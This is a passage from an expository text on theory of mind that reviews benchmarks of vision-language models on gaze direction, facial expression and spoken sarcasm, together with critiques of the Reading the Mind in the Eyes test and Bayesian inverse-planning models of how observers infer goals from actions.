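A preference for the head doesn't explain all of the gap with people. GPT-5.2 was wrong more than half the time even when the man's head pointed at the right answer. In about half of the sets where it stuck to one answer, his head wasn't facing the object it chose. It seems to have judged head direction poorly and made almost no use of the eyes.

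Zhang and colleagues checked several other explanations:

- **Naming the objects.** Another model, Moondream3, located a named object wrongly in only 25 of 8,000 cases. Telling GPT-5.2 the order of the objects from left to right improved its score by just two points.
- **Understanding the task.** Instructions on how to solve it, such as focusing on the eyes, made no significant difference to any model except InternLM-XComposer2, which changed by less than one point.
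- **Image quality.** People did well with images of the same resolution, and GPT-5.2 did no better with sharper ones.
- **Size and age.** Among the models in the early round, neither the number of parameters nor the release date predicted accuracy.

Models also divide an image into small patches before processing it, which might lose details of the eyes. Zhang and colleagues reply that this can't be the only cause, because Gaze-LLE has the same bias. That isn't a strong argument, since Gaze-LLE's image encoder works on patches too.

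They think the main cause is that the training data contains few clear pictures of eyes, and even fewer in which the eyes and head point in different directions. To check this, they retrained Gaze-LLE on 70% of the photographs from both studies and tested it on another 20%.

| Photographs | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Head free | 65% | 77% |
| Head and eyes agree | 63% | 70% |
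| Head and eyes differ | 16% | 34% |

Accuracy more than doubled where the head was misleading, as their explanation predicts. But it rose by slightly more percentage points, from 64% to 86%, on the pilot photographs, in which the women had moved their heads freely, so the model probably also got better at the task in general. The retrained model got about 98% of its training photographs right, so much of what it learned didn't carry over to new ones. The same three people appear in both the training and the test photographs, so some of the improvement may be specific to their faces.

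Other evidence supports this explanation. In *Gaze4HRI*, Sezer, Küçük and colleagues (2026) filmed 52 people looking at known points around a robot arm and tested specialised networks that estimate the angle of gaze. One network, PureGaze, erred by 10 to 12 degrees, depending on the lighting, after training on a dataset with extreme head positions, and by 15 to 18 degrees after training on a different dataset. The better version was also the only system that coped with every condition, including conflicts between head and eye direction, except steep downward gaze.

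### When head and eyes agree

Suppose that head and eyes point at the same object in 90 out of 100 photographs. A system that ignored the eyes could still score 90%. A system that read the eyes but sometimes misjudged distances might score the same, so the score wouldn't show which system could detect a sidelong glance.

A gaze test needs photographs in which the head points at one object and the eyes at another, just as the false-belief task needs Maxi to hold a wrong belief. The model Gaze-LLE had performed as well as people on GazeFollow, a standard collection of everyday photographs from the internet. In Zhang and colleagues' test, before retraining, it got 63% right when head and eyes pointed at the same object and 16% when they didn't. Testing it only on photographs where they matched would have greatly overstated its ability to tell where the eyes are looking.

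In ordinary life, a person's head and eyes often point the same way. *Eye Gaze-Informed and Context-Aware Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction in Shared Spaces* (2026) tracked pedestrians in virtual reality and used both cues to predict where they would walk. The cues gave similar information when the target was within a person's natural field of view, and more distinct information when it was farther to the side. The eyes also reach a target before the head does, so a photograph taken at that moment shows the eyes on the target but the head not yet facing it.

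Following the head is therefore a sensible strategy, and it may be good enough for a robot that only needs to know which shelf a customer is facing. Zhang and colleagues have no figures on how often head and eye direction conflict in daily life, but they expect small conflicts to be common because moving the eyes takes less effort than turning the head. Following the head also misses some of the most informative cases, such as Ana's glances at the clock while she faces Ben, or the actor who looked towards the toy without moving the head.

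### Targets and relationships

Other tests use more varied scenes. *Eyes on VLM* (Wang, Vuillecard and colleagues, 2026) introduced EyeVLM, a benchmark with two kinds of task. In one, a model marks the point where someone in a picture is looking. In the other, it judges relations between people, such as whether two people are looking at each other or at the same thing.

The table gives the average error in gaze direction and, for the two relations, an F1 score. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model finds most of the real cases without many false alarms. MTGS is a specialised gaze model.

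| Model | Direction error | Looking at each other | Sharing attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTGS | 11.0° | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.4° | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.4° | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 29.9° | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, after training on gaze | 14.2° | 0.93 | 0.72 |

GPT-5.4 had twice the direction error of MTGS but came close to it on mutual gaze. Wang, Vuillecard and colleagues suggest that judging gaze relations depends less on exact geometry and more on understanding the social situation, which general models learn from text and images. Their prompting experiments fit this explanation, since step-by-step reasoning and worked examples cut Qwen3-VL-8B's direction error from 48.5 to 30.7 degrees on the full GazeFollow test but lowered its scores on relations.

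In the shared attention test, half of the pairs were sharing attention, so a model that always said yes would get an F1 of 0.67. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only slightly higher, and the untrained Qwen model scored lower. The results for mutual gaze are more convincing. Performance fell almost to chance when Wang, Vuillecard and colleagues removed the images, so the models did need the pictures. But two people looking at each other usually face each other as well, so the models may not have needed to see their eyes.

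*VL4Gaze* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2025), an earlier benchmark, gives similar evidence about gaze targets. It turned the GazeFollow photographs into 489,000 questions about what people are looking at, the direction and target point of their gaze, and whether a question is too ambiguous to answer. When choosing among eight directions, GPT-5 was right 44% of the time, Claude 4 Opus 49% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 58%. A small Qwen model reached 85% after training on such questions. A larger Qwen model had written the object descriptions and graded the answers about them, which may have favoured the small one on that task. The direction results are more reliable because the correct answers come from points that people had marked.

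Newer models do better. Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LookAnything*, published a benchmark in November 2026 along with a small gaze model of the same name, and compared it with 33 general and robotics models. These are some of the results:

| Model | Eye contact with the camera | Choosing the target from options | Direction, out of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82% | not given | 39% |
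| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 84% | 61% | 79% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 82% | 51% | 57% |
| Grok 4.6 | 71% | 51% | 64% |
| LookAnything | 85% | 76% | 86% |

The best general models nearly matched LookAnything on eye contact but were well behind it at finding gaze targets. LookAnything had an advantage because it was trained on 303,000 similar questions. Some of the other tasks also measure more than gaze. Gemini 3.7 Flash did much worse than GPT-5.6 Sol at drawing a box around the target but was more accurate at marking it with a point, so its trouble may have been partly with drawing boxes.

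Gemini's large improvement on direction, from 39% to 79%, doesn't show that the newer model uses the eyes. Neither this benchmark nor EyeVLM nor VL4Gaze varies the eyes while keeping the head still, so a model could have improved by judging head orientation better. Finding out would require testing the newer models on photographs like those of Zhang and colleagues.

### What the other person sees

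A model that can identify what a person is looking at may still be unable to work out how it looks to that person. *Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests this by showing a model a picture of a monkey facing a card from the opposite side and asking what the monkey sees on it. To answer, the model has to work out how the card looks when rotated by 180 degrees. Of the models tested, 91% scored below chance (25%), and in about three-quarters of the errors the model described the card as it appears from the camera's position.

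Scores below chance mean that the models were making a consistent mistake, like someone who follows the head when the eyes point elsewhere. A model may not account for the monkey's different view, or it may account for this but be unable to work out how the card looks when rotated. The test includes separate controls for each cause, because only the first would be a failure to consider another's point of view. A person who says "I know it looks different to her, but I can't picture how" has understood something about her perspective, even if he gives the wrong answer.

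## Facial expression and tone of voice

Ben can learn more from Ana's face than where she is looking. If she reads a message on her phone and her face falls, he can tell at once that she is upset. To work out that she thinks she was turned down for a job, he also needs to know that she was waiting to hear about one.

Seeing that Ana is upset is emotion recognition, and it may not require theory of mind. Someone could learn to match faces with words such as "sad" and "afraid", as a birdwatcher learns to match shapes and markings with the names of birds, without considering what a sad person is sad about or what she will do next. No one could learn to recognize Ana's belief about the job this way, because no facial expression is specific to that belief.

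By contrast, *AffToM* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of emotional understanding, argues that emotion belongs at the core of theory of mind because people attribute emotions by keeping track of what others think. This is more convincing for some emotions than for others. To see that someone is embarrassed, an observer normally has to suppose that she thinks other people have noticed something, while seeing that someone is startled requires much less inference about her thoughts. If theory of mind includes using mental states to explain and predict behaviour, correctly naming the emotion on a face is at most a first step.

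### The eyes test

The best-known test of this kind is the Reading the Mind in the Eyes test, which Baron-Cohen and colleagues published in its current form in 2001. It has 36 black-and-white photographs of the area around a person's eyes. For each, the participant chooses which of four words best describes what the person is thinking or feeling. One photograph comes with the words "aghast", "baffled", "distrustful" and "terrified", and the official answer is "distrustful". Most people score between 26 and 30, according to *Capacity of Generative AI to Interpret Human Emotions From Visual and Textual Data*, and clinicians treat a score below 22 as a sign of serious difficulty.

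In the 2001 study, 15 autistic participants scored lower on average than other people, though later studies haven't always found a difference. Researchers have since used the test in more than 1,500 studies and with over 75 clinical groups. In *The Association Between Mentalizing and Psychopathology*, Johnson, Kivity and colleagues combined results from people with autism, schizophrenia, eating disorders and several personality disorders. The test is popular partly because healthy adults rarely get everything right, so it can distinguish between them, which most theory-of-mind tests can't do.

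According to Eddy, Baron-Cohen and colleagues think that people do the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test by rapidly and unconsciously matching the eyes with remembered expressions and the words for them.

### Emotions, vocabulary and the answer key

In *Theory of Mind Is Not Theory of Emotion*, Oakley, Brewer and colleagues (2016) examined whether the eyes test measures emotion recognition instead of theory of mind. Many autistic people have alexithymia, or difficulty identifying their own emotions, and people with alexithymia are worse at matching faces with emotion words. This could explain why autistic people sometimes do badly on the test.

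Oakley and colleagues compared 19 autistic adults with 23 others who had similar levels of alexithymia. Everyone took the eyes test, watched a 15-minute film of four people socialising, and answered 45 questions about what the characters thought, felt and intended. The table gives the average scores with the participants grouped first by autism and then by alexithymia.

| Group | Eyes test, out of 36 | Film test, out of 45 |
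|---|---|---|
| Autistic | 26.3 | 31.2 |
| Not autistic | 26.7 | 35.7 |
| Severe alexithymia | 24.7 | 34.7 |
| No severe alexithymia | 27.4 | 33.2 |

Autism clearly affected scores on the film test but had almost no effect on those for the eyes test, while alexithymia lowered only those on the eyes test. These results would be expected if the eyes test measured emotion recognition and the film test measured something closer to theory of mind. Oakley and colleagues also point to young people with conduct disorder, who tend to recognise emotions poorly but do about as well as others on different theory-of-mind tasks, and to people with dementia who show the reverse.

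However, only 14 of the participants had severe alexithymia, and later studies found different results. *Alexithymia and Social Cognition in the General Population* found the opposite pattern, in which alexithymia predicted scores on the film test but not on the eyes test. The eyes test was unusually unreliable in that sample, so the lack of a link is hard to interpret. *No association between alexithymia and emotion recognition or theory of mind* reports no link with either ability in adolescents. Oakley, Brewer and colleagues (2019) note in *No evidence for an opposite pattern of cognitive performance in autistic individuals* that other researchers reanalysed the 2016 data and confirmed the link between alexithymia and the eyes test. But the reanalysis used the same 42 people, so it can't show whether the link holds for anyone else.

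In *A psychometric analysis of the reading the mind in the eyes test*, Olderbak, Wilhelm and colleagues (2015) developed a shorter version of the test and found that scores were strongly related to vocabulary but only moderately to emotion perception. Participants can look words up in a glossary, but having to check what "aghast" means still puts them at a disadvantage.

It is also unclear whether the official answers are correct. The photographs come from magazines, and the test's creators came up with the four words offered for each one. They tried each item on eight judges and kept the words if at least five chose the intended answer and no more than two agreed on another. The Transmitter's *It's past time to stop using the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test* describes a 2019 study in which people answered in their own words. Fewer than 10% of the responses meant something similar to the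 official answer, and only 40% matched it in being positive, negative or neutral. When people choose from the four words, they pick the official answer about 70% of the time.

People who rated the "distrustful" photograph without seeing any words gave it a positive rating on average, but all four answer choices are negative. Many people who choose "distrustful" may do so only because the other three words seem worse. The official answers also don't always match the most common choice in other countries. Researchers in China had to change one because over 60% of their participants chose a different word.

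Adding up 36 answers into one score makes sense only if the answers depend on much the same ability. In that case, people who do well on some photographs should tend to do well on the rest. Higgins, Savalei and colleagues (2025), in *Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test Scores Demonstrate Poor Structural Properties*, looked for this pattern in nine data sets, the largest from 9,267 people. The assumption of a single ability didn't fit any of them well, and neither did the assumption of separate abilities for positive, negative and neutral expressions.

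Some of the same researchers had earlier reviewed 1,461 studies that used the test. They found that 63% of the studies gave no evidence of its validity in any of six standard categories, and that the evidence in the rest was often poor. They also object to a circular argument in this literature, in which researchers cite the low scores of autistic people to show that the test measures theory of mind, and then cite the same scores to show that autistic people lack theory of mind.

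Murphy and Hall (2024), in *How a strong measurement validity review can go astray*, defend the eyes test. They argue that the review blurred the difference between a bad test and one whose users report too little about it. They are right that a study's failure to report on validity isn't evidence against the test. They also think the reviewers gave too much weight to how the items fit together and too little to how the scores relate to other measures. *Sources of individual variability in a pragmatic reference game* cites one such relationship, a correlation of 0.49 between the eyes test and a test of understanding characters in a short story.

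The reviewers replied in *Why most research based on the Reading the Mind in the Eyes* (2024) that they had considered several kinds of evidence, including relations with other measures, and still thought researchers should stop using the test. They say Murphy and Hall consider the scores generally valid measures of emotion recognition. If so, that defence would support using the test for that purpose, but it wouldn't show that a high scorer is good at working out what people believe or intend.

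### The same face in another setting

Even a flawless eyes test would rely on the assumption that a given expression goes with a particular state of mind. In 2019, Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues reviewed whether the evidence supports this assumption for anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. People scowl when angry and smile when happy more often than chance. But they also express anger in many other ways, and the same facial movements can accompany different emotions. How people express an emotion also varies with culture and situation. Barrett and colleagues concluded that nobody can reliably infer what a person feels from the face alone.

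Alan Cowen, Dacher Keltner and colleagues, who defend a newer version of the theory of basic emotions, replied that six emotions and a few stereotyped faces were too narrow a test. They think people express more than twenty emotions, often blended together, using the voice and body as well as the face. In 2021, Cowen and colleagues used a neural network to analyse six million online videos from 144 countries, and found that 16 facial expressions tended to occur in similar situations around the world. This is good evidence that expressions aren't arbitrary. However, the network had learned its categories from people's ratings of faces, so the study shows when people look triumphant to others but not how often they feel triumphant.

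Context can also change how people interpret a facial expression. In 2012, Hillel Aviezer, Yaacov Trope and Alexander Todorov showed people photographs of professional tennis players who had just won or lost an important point. People who saw only the faces couldn't tell the winners from the losers, but those who saw only the bodies could. When the researchers swapped the winners' and losers' faces, people judged the same face as positive or negative depending on the body it was on. Such intense emotions may be a special case, since a winner's face can look pained. How people interpret a mild smile might depend less on the body.

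### Upside-down eyes

In 2024, Strachan, Pansardi and colleagues gave the eyes test to GPT-4o, then OpenAI's newest model that could take images (*GPT-4o reads the mind in the eyes*). They ran the test 25 times with the photographs upright and 25 times with them upside down, and compared the results with those of 51 adults. They wanted to know whether the model, like people, would be worse at reading upside-down faces.

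GPT-4o did better than people on upright photographs of eyes and worse on inverted ones. Inverting the photographs lowered people's accuracy by about 15% and GPT-4o's by more than 50%.

GPT-4o might have seen the original photographs and answers during training, because they have been online for years. Strachan and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with a newer version of the test, which has 37 colour photographs of people of several races. This version first went online in April 2024, after GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023. They ran the model 200 times in each orientation and tested 400 people. The results were similar, and GPT-4o scored below chance on inverted eyes. It was also more accurate for white faces than for others, but the people showed no such difference overall.

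An AI system can score above the human average without having better insight into minds. Before finalising the original test, its creators tried it on 225 people and kept a photograph only if at least half chose the official answer and no more than a quarter agreed on any other. A system that always gave that group's most popular answer would therefore get all 36 right, while most people in the group would sometimes choose a different one. GPT-4o could have beaten people on the original test by predicting which word most of them would pick. This explanation is weaker for the newer test, whose answers are based on the states that the people in the photographs were posing.

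The model's mistakes also differed from people's when the eyes were upside down. With upright eyes, both people and GPT-4o tended to mistake "threatening" for "angry". People still did so when the eyes were inverted, but GPT-4o kept answering "scared", the mistake people made least. Strachan and colleagues suggest that the model's training data contained few inverted faces. OpenAI also warns that its models have trouble with rotated images, so the fall in accuracy may have little to do with faces.

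The researchers emphasise that GPT-4o's mistakes were far more consistent than people's. Some of this consistency is expected, because 200 runs of one model are more like one person taking the test 200 times than like 200 different people. It still matters in practice, because a person who misreads a threatening face may be corrected by someone who sees it differently, but many copies of the same model may all misread it in the same way.

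### Gestures and stories

Later tests show models more than a pair of eyes. *SafeGesture* (2026) tests whether models can give the right safety response to a hand gesture in one of eight working situations. GPT-4o identified the gesture 98.4% of the time but gave the right response only 53.3% of the time. None of the other four models, all open, gave the right response more than 56.2% of the time.

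The models mostly failed because they couldn't work out what a gesture called for in the situation, even though they could name it. When the testers told them in words which gesture it was, their scores rose by at most 3.2 percentage points. Four of the five models also hardly ever expressed uncertainty, which is worrying in a system meant to monitor safety. GPT-4o was more than two years old by then, so newer models may do better.

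Traffic gestures can also be ambiguous. A raised hand can be an order to stop or a thank-you to a driver who has already stopped. In *Can Vision-Language Models Understand and Interpret Dynamic Gestures from Pedestrians?*, Bossen, Møgelmose and Greer (2025) asked models with no special training to describe and classify such gestures. Some could interpret them, but none was accurate enough to trust on the road.

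Films show faces and gestures as part of a story. Most benchmarks with pictures or video ask about beliefs and intentions in household scenes, according to *CoMMET* (2026). MoMentS, a 2025 benchmark, instead asks about short films and covers seven kinds of mental state, including emotions. A film's dialogue can reveal much of the answer, though, and *Video-Only ToM* (2026) notes that models do significantly worse on such tests with only the video.

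In *MultivationBench*, Chung, Chan and colleagues (2026) measured how much the pictures contribute. They asked models why characters acted as they did in 1,000 picture stories from films and social media. In one story, a woman alone at a formal dinner reaches for her phone, apparently out of curiosity. Two pictures later, the phone shows a family photograph, which makes it more likely that she is lonely.

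Some questions have several correct answers, so the table gives both an F1 score, which allows partial credit, and the share of questions on which the model chose exactly the right set of answers. The text included descriptions of the pictures, so models that received only text still had visual cues in words.

| Model and input | F1 | Exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.1-Fast, pictures and text | 55% | 32% |
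| Grok-4.1-Fast, text only | 54% | 31% |
| Grok-4.1-Fast, pictures only | 37% | 23% |
| Gemini-3-Flash, pictures and text | 54% | 36% |
| Gemini-3-Flash, text only | 49% | 14% |
| Gemini-3-Flash, pictures only | 38% | 27% |

Grok did almost as well without the pictures, so we can't infer much from its overall score about whether it could read the characters' faces and posture. Gemini's result is harder to interpret. Without the pictures, it still chose plausible motives but seldom the exact set, perhaps because it picked too many. The pictures may have helped it rule some out.

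### What the voice adds

If the woman with the hideous jumper says "It's lovely, just what I wanted", a transcript can't show whether she drew out "lovely" or said it flatly. People often signal sarcasm through the pitch, loudness and rhythm of their speech (prosody). They may also use their eyes. Byom and Mutlu report that speakers in Western cultures tend to look away as they make a sarcastic remark.

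The Awareness of Social Inference Test uses the difference between what people say and how they say it. Skye McDonald and colleagues developed it to assess people with brain injuries. In the first part, participants watch actors in short scenes and name the emotion. In the other parts, they watch conversations in which someone is sincere, sarcastic or lying, and answer questions about what that person is thinking, feeling, doing and trying to say. The actors perform some of the scripts once sincerely and once sarcastically, so a participant who attended only to the words would give the same answers both times.

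Adults with traumatic brain injury or schizophrenia do worse than others at recognising the emotions in the test. Because the face, voice, words and situation appear together, the test is closer to ordinary life than the eyes test, but a low score doesn't show which of them caused the difficulty. Byom and Mutlu add that participants in such tests have time to watch and think before they answer, so the results may overestimate how well they would cope in a real conversation.

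No single tone of voice marks sarcasm. *When Models Hear What They Expect* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) notes that sarcastic speakers tend to slow down in many languages, but that studies of English differ on whether they raise or lower their pitch. Listeners can still recognise sarcasm from prosody alone, sometimes from the opening of a remark, before they hear any word that signals it.

### Models listening for sarcasm

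Chen, Wei and colleagues tested two models that take sound as well as text, Qwen2.5-Omni and Qwen3-Omni, on clips from English-language sitcoms and Mandarin stand-up comedy. About half of the clips were sarcastic. The researchers reduced the audience's laughter because it might have given the answer away. The models got the transcript, the recording, or both. In some conditions, a filter made the words unintelligible but kept the melody and rhythm of the speech.

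Both models usually did best with the transcript and the full recording. But the recording also made Qwen3-Omni more likely to label clips sarcastic. In English, it missed fewer sarcastic clips (a drop equal to 7.5% of all clips) but raised more false alarms (a rise of 9.8%), so it made slightly more mistakes overall. Its F1 score still went up, because F1 doesn't count remarks correctly identified as not sarcastic. In Mandarin, it made slightly fewer mistakes.

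The clips that the models wrongly called sarcastic tended to have a high pitch and irregular pauses, although real sarcasm in the English clips had a lower pitch than other speech. To test whether these features caused the mistakes, the researchers changed only the pitch and pauses of clips that weren't sarcastic. The models then called up to 60% of them sarcastic, and the same changes also misled Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. The models had apparently learned a stereotype of how sarcasm sounds.

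*CLASH* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) also separated words from delivery, by altering English and Mandarin recordings and playing the different versions to Qwen3-Omni. The table shows how often the model gave a randomly chosen sarcastic clip a higher sarcasm score than a randomly chosen non-sarcastic one. Guessing would give 50%.

| Recording | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 78% | 73% |
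| Words clear, delivery flattened | 67% | 69% |
| Words unintelligible, pitch kept | 37% | 55% |
| Words unintelligible, delivery flattened | 34% | 47% |

The model did much better with clear words and a flat delivery than with the original pitch and no intelligible words. Part of the gap in English arose because the sarcastic clips were longer and the model gave long unintelligible clips lower scores. After Sun and colleagues corrected for length, the gap in English shrank from 30 percentage points to about 14, while in Mandarin it stayed at about 15. When the words were unintelligible, the model never labelled a speaker as sarcastic. People might also struggle with such distorted recordings, so this isn't quite a fair comparison with human listeners.

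The two studies can be reconciled, although tone misled Qwen3-Omni in one and hardly affected its answers in the other. In the study by Chen, Wei and colleagues, the false alarms appeared when the model had both a transcript and a recording, and it seems to have looked for a mismatch between innocent words and an expressive voice. Without words, it had nothing to compare the voice with. Looking for a mismatch is a reasonable way to detect sarcasm, but the model misjudged which voices clash with the words.

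A system can learn to make better use of sound. In *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models on Spoken Sarcasm Detection* (2025), researchers trained a classifier to detect sarcasm using features that large models had extracted from text, sound and video. Adding sound to text and video raised its F1 score from 67% to 75% on one set of clips and from 65% to 73% on another. Since the classifier already had the words, the improvement probably came from how people said them.

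*ProSarc* (2026) describes a system that detects sarcasm from sound alone by looking for moments when a speaker's delivery departs from the emotional tone of the whole remark. It reached an F1 score of 75% on sitcom clips but only 63% on spontaneous speech from podcasts. Human judges reviewed the 50 clips the system was least sure about and found that in 24% of them, a listener would have had to see the speaker to recognise the sarcasm.

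## Interpreting actions

Ana can often tell what Ben wants even when he is too far away for her to see his eyes or hear his voice. If he crosses the street, tries the door of a bakery and then walks on to another, she will conclude that he wants something from a bakery and that he thought the first one was open.

People see minds even in simple moving shapes. In 1944, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short film in which two triangles and a circle move around a box with a door. Almost everyone described it as a story about characters, often with a chase or a fight. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum note in *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009) that adults see minds in such films even when the experimenter tells them not to.

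Infants already have expectations about how such shapes will move. In 1995, György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and colleagues showed one-year-olds a small circle jumping over a barrier to reach a large one, and then took the barrier away. The infants looked longer when the small circle still jumped than when it went straight across, and psychologists take longer looking as a sign of surprise. In related experiments, infants could infer the goal, the surroundings or the movement if they knew the other two. Gergely and Csibra thought that infants could do this without considering beliefs, whereas Ana does consider them when she concludes that Ben thought the bakery was open.

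These inferences depend on an assumption of rational action, meaning that people tend to choose whatever actions will get them what they want with the least effort, given what they believe. Ben is acting rationally in this sense if he takes the short way to the shop, even if he doesn't need any bread or is wrong about the opening hours. If he wandered around at random, Ana would learn little about what he wanted.

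### Planning in reverse

Someone who plans starts with a goal and works out what to do. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum proposed that observers work out a person's goal from their actions by running a model of this process in reverse, which they call inverse planning.

The calculation begins with the person's location, the possible moves and the penalty for each move. In the mazes that Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum used, each straight step carried a penalty of one unit and each diagonal step about 1.4 until the person reached the goal, so the best plan was the shortest route.

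The next step is to take each possible goal in turn and work out how good every move would be for someone who had that goal. People don't always make the best move, so the model assumes only that better moves are exponentially more likely:

P(action | goal, situation) ∝ exp(β × value of the action)

The vertical bar means "given", and ∝ means "is proportional to". The number β is how reliably the person picks good moves. If β is zero, every move is equally likely, and if it is very high, the person almost always follows the best route.

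Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, then gives the probability of each goal:

P(goal | actions, situation) ∝ P(actions | goal, situation) × P(goal | situation)

In words, a goal is likely if it would have made these actions likely and was plausible to begin with.

Suppose Ben leaves the office for lunch, with café A to the left and café B to the right, and Ana thinks he is equally likely to want either. A step towards his goal is worth 2 units more to him than a step away, and β is 1. Ben is then e², or about 7.4, times as likely to step towards his goal as away from it, so he steps towards it 88% of the time. If he takes one step towards B, the probability that he is going there rises to 88%. After a second step, the odds are about 55 to 1, or 98%. If Ben were more erratic, with a β of 0.5, the first step would make B only 73% likely.

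Background knowledge can change the result a great deal. Suppose B is closed on Mondays, today is Monday, and Ana and Ben both know this. Before Ben moves, Ana might then give only a 5% chance that he is going to B. One step towards it raises the chance to 28%, and two steps raise it to 74%. If instead B has closed unexpectedly and only Ana has heard, the closure is no reason to think Ben is going elsewhere, so the original 88% and 98% still hold. She should conclude that he wants to eat at B and falsely believes it is open.

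An observer using inverse planning can choose only among the goals she has thought of. If Ben is on his way to a bank next door to B, and Ana hasn't considered the bank, she will soon be almost certain, wrongly, that he is going to B.

To test the theory, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum showed 16 people a film of a dot moving through a maze towards one of three marked goals. They paused the film at various points and asked how likely each goal was. In some mazes, the dot had to go around a solid wall whether it was heading for goal A or goal B. In others, the wall had a gap that offered a shortcut to B. When the dot went around a wall with a gap, people thought B less likely than when it moved in exactly the same way around a solid wall, because they took into account that it hadn't used the shortcut.

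### The food trucks

In those mazes, the dot was assumed to know where everything was. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) extended the theory to people who can be mistaken.

In their main example, a hungry student leaves his office for lunch. A Korean, a Lebanese and a Mexican food truck sometimes visit the campus, which has only two parking spots for them. He can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. He walks past the Korean truck and around the building, sees the Lebanese truck there, turns back and goes to the Korean truck.

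People who watched the film concluded that he liked Mexican food best, then Korean, then Lebanese, and that he had expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building, although that truck never appears. This is the best explanation of his route, because he passed up the Korean truck in the hope of something better and turned back when he saw the Lebanese one.

For a single action, the calculation is:

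P(beliefs, desires, percept, situation | action) ∝ P(action | new belief, desires) × P(new belief | percept, old belief) × P(percept | situation) × P(old belief, desires, situation)

A percept is what the student sees. The factors on the right-hand side give, from left to right, how likely he is to act this way given that belief and those desires, how he revises his belief after looking, what he can see from where he stands, and how plausible the combination was before he moved. The full model repeats this for every step he takes.

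Sixteen people rated the student's desires and his original belief in 73 such scenarios. In a second experiment, 176 people couldn't see the food carts and had to infer their locations from a man's route. They knew that he preferred Afghani food to Burmese and Burmese to Colombian, and that the Afghani and Burmese carts might be closed. In one scenario, he looks at the northern spot, walks far enough to see the western one, and returns to the north to eat. Most people concluded that the Burmese cart was in the north and the Afghani cart in the west. If he had found the Colombian cart in the west, he would have gone on to look in the east, so he must have found the Afghani cart closed. An observer who assumed that every cart was open couldn't explain why he turned back.

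The table shows how closely several models matched people's average ratings. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 means no relationship.

| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Hidden carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full inverse planning | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| The person always knows where everything is | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Movement cues only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

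A model that couldn't represent mistaken beliefs was also worse at inferring desires, because inferences about beliefs and desires depend on each other. An observer can infer that the student wanted Mexican food only by supposing that he thought the Mexican food truck might be there.

The match is impressive but has limits. Baker and colleagues left out five further scenarios in which no rational person would have acted as the student did, so the results don't show how people interpret behaviour that makes little sense. The scenarios fell into seven types, such as going straight to the near truck or checking the far spot and coming back. The model predicted how ratings of desire differed between types, but not within them. It did somewhat better at predicting how ratings of belief differed within a type.

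Many psychology experiments have found that real people often choose badly. This is a problem for the theory only if observers expect bad choices. Baker and colleagues suggest that people may assume others are more rational than they are, which would explain why demonstrations of irrationality are so surprising. They also think people probably plan quite well when they only have to walk somewhere to get food.

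### Quicker rules

Ana may not be doing anything as elaborate as inverse planning when she sees Ben walking towards a café. She could just assume that he wants whatever he is heading for. This rule is quick, and in most everyday cases it gives the same answer.

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum tested a rule of this kind, which looks only at the latest direction of movement, against three versions of inverse planning. In one experiment, people judged where the dot was going, as described above. In another, they saw a longer stretch of its route and judged what its goal had been at an earlier moment. In a third, they watched it make several trips and predicted how it would travel from a new starting point. These are the correlations with people's judgements:

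| Model | Current goal | Earlier goal | Future route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal that can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Goal with a possible stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest direction only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The quick rule matched people's judgments of the dot's current goal almost as well as the best model did. It did worse in a few cases where the dot's last steps fitted A and B equally well. People thought A was nearly twice as likely as B because the dot had earlier ignored a shortcut to B, whereas the rule rated the two about equally. The rule failed badly at matching people's predictions of future routes. If the dot always passed through the same spot, however far out of its way, people expected it to do so again. Similarly, someone who regularly goes home from work by way of the market probably has shopping to do.

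In the food-truck study, a model based on movement cues matched people's ratings of belief about as well as inverse planning did. But it needed ten weights fitted to people's answers in the first experiment and 48 new ones in the second, and it still did much worse than inverse planning on desires and hidden carts.

These results are good evidence against the particular rules the researchers tried, but weaker evidence that people use inverse planning, partly because no single version of it fitted people's judgements best in all three experiments. The version that allowed the goal to change fitted best in two, and the version that allowed a stop on the way fitted best in the third. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum reply that people may choose whichever kind of goal best explains everything they have seen. The researchers calculated which kind this would be in each experiment, and it was always the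 one that fitted people's judgements best.

Baker and colleagues' theory covers only which conclusions people reach from the evidence, and leaves open how they reach them. People might guess at a person's beliefs, use the guess to work out the desires, and then go back and correct the beliefs. They might also have learned fast approximations for familiar cases. Leaving the method open makes the theory more believable but harder to refute, since a quick rule that always gave the right answer would count as a way of carrying it out. Hu and colleagues list two rival accounts of how people get from actions to mental states. In one, people simulate the other person's decision, and in the other, they go directly from visible features to a mental state. Simulation is hardly a rival here, because an observer could do inverse planning by running her own planning in reverse.

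The near-tie on current goals suggests that a test needs to include detours, missed shortcuts and people who turn back. If everyone walks straight to what they want, a system that only tracks the direction of movement will do as well as one that also accounts for people's beliefs and the effort their actions take.

### From belief to action and back

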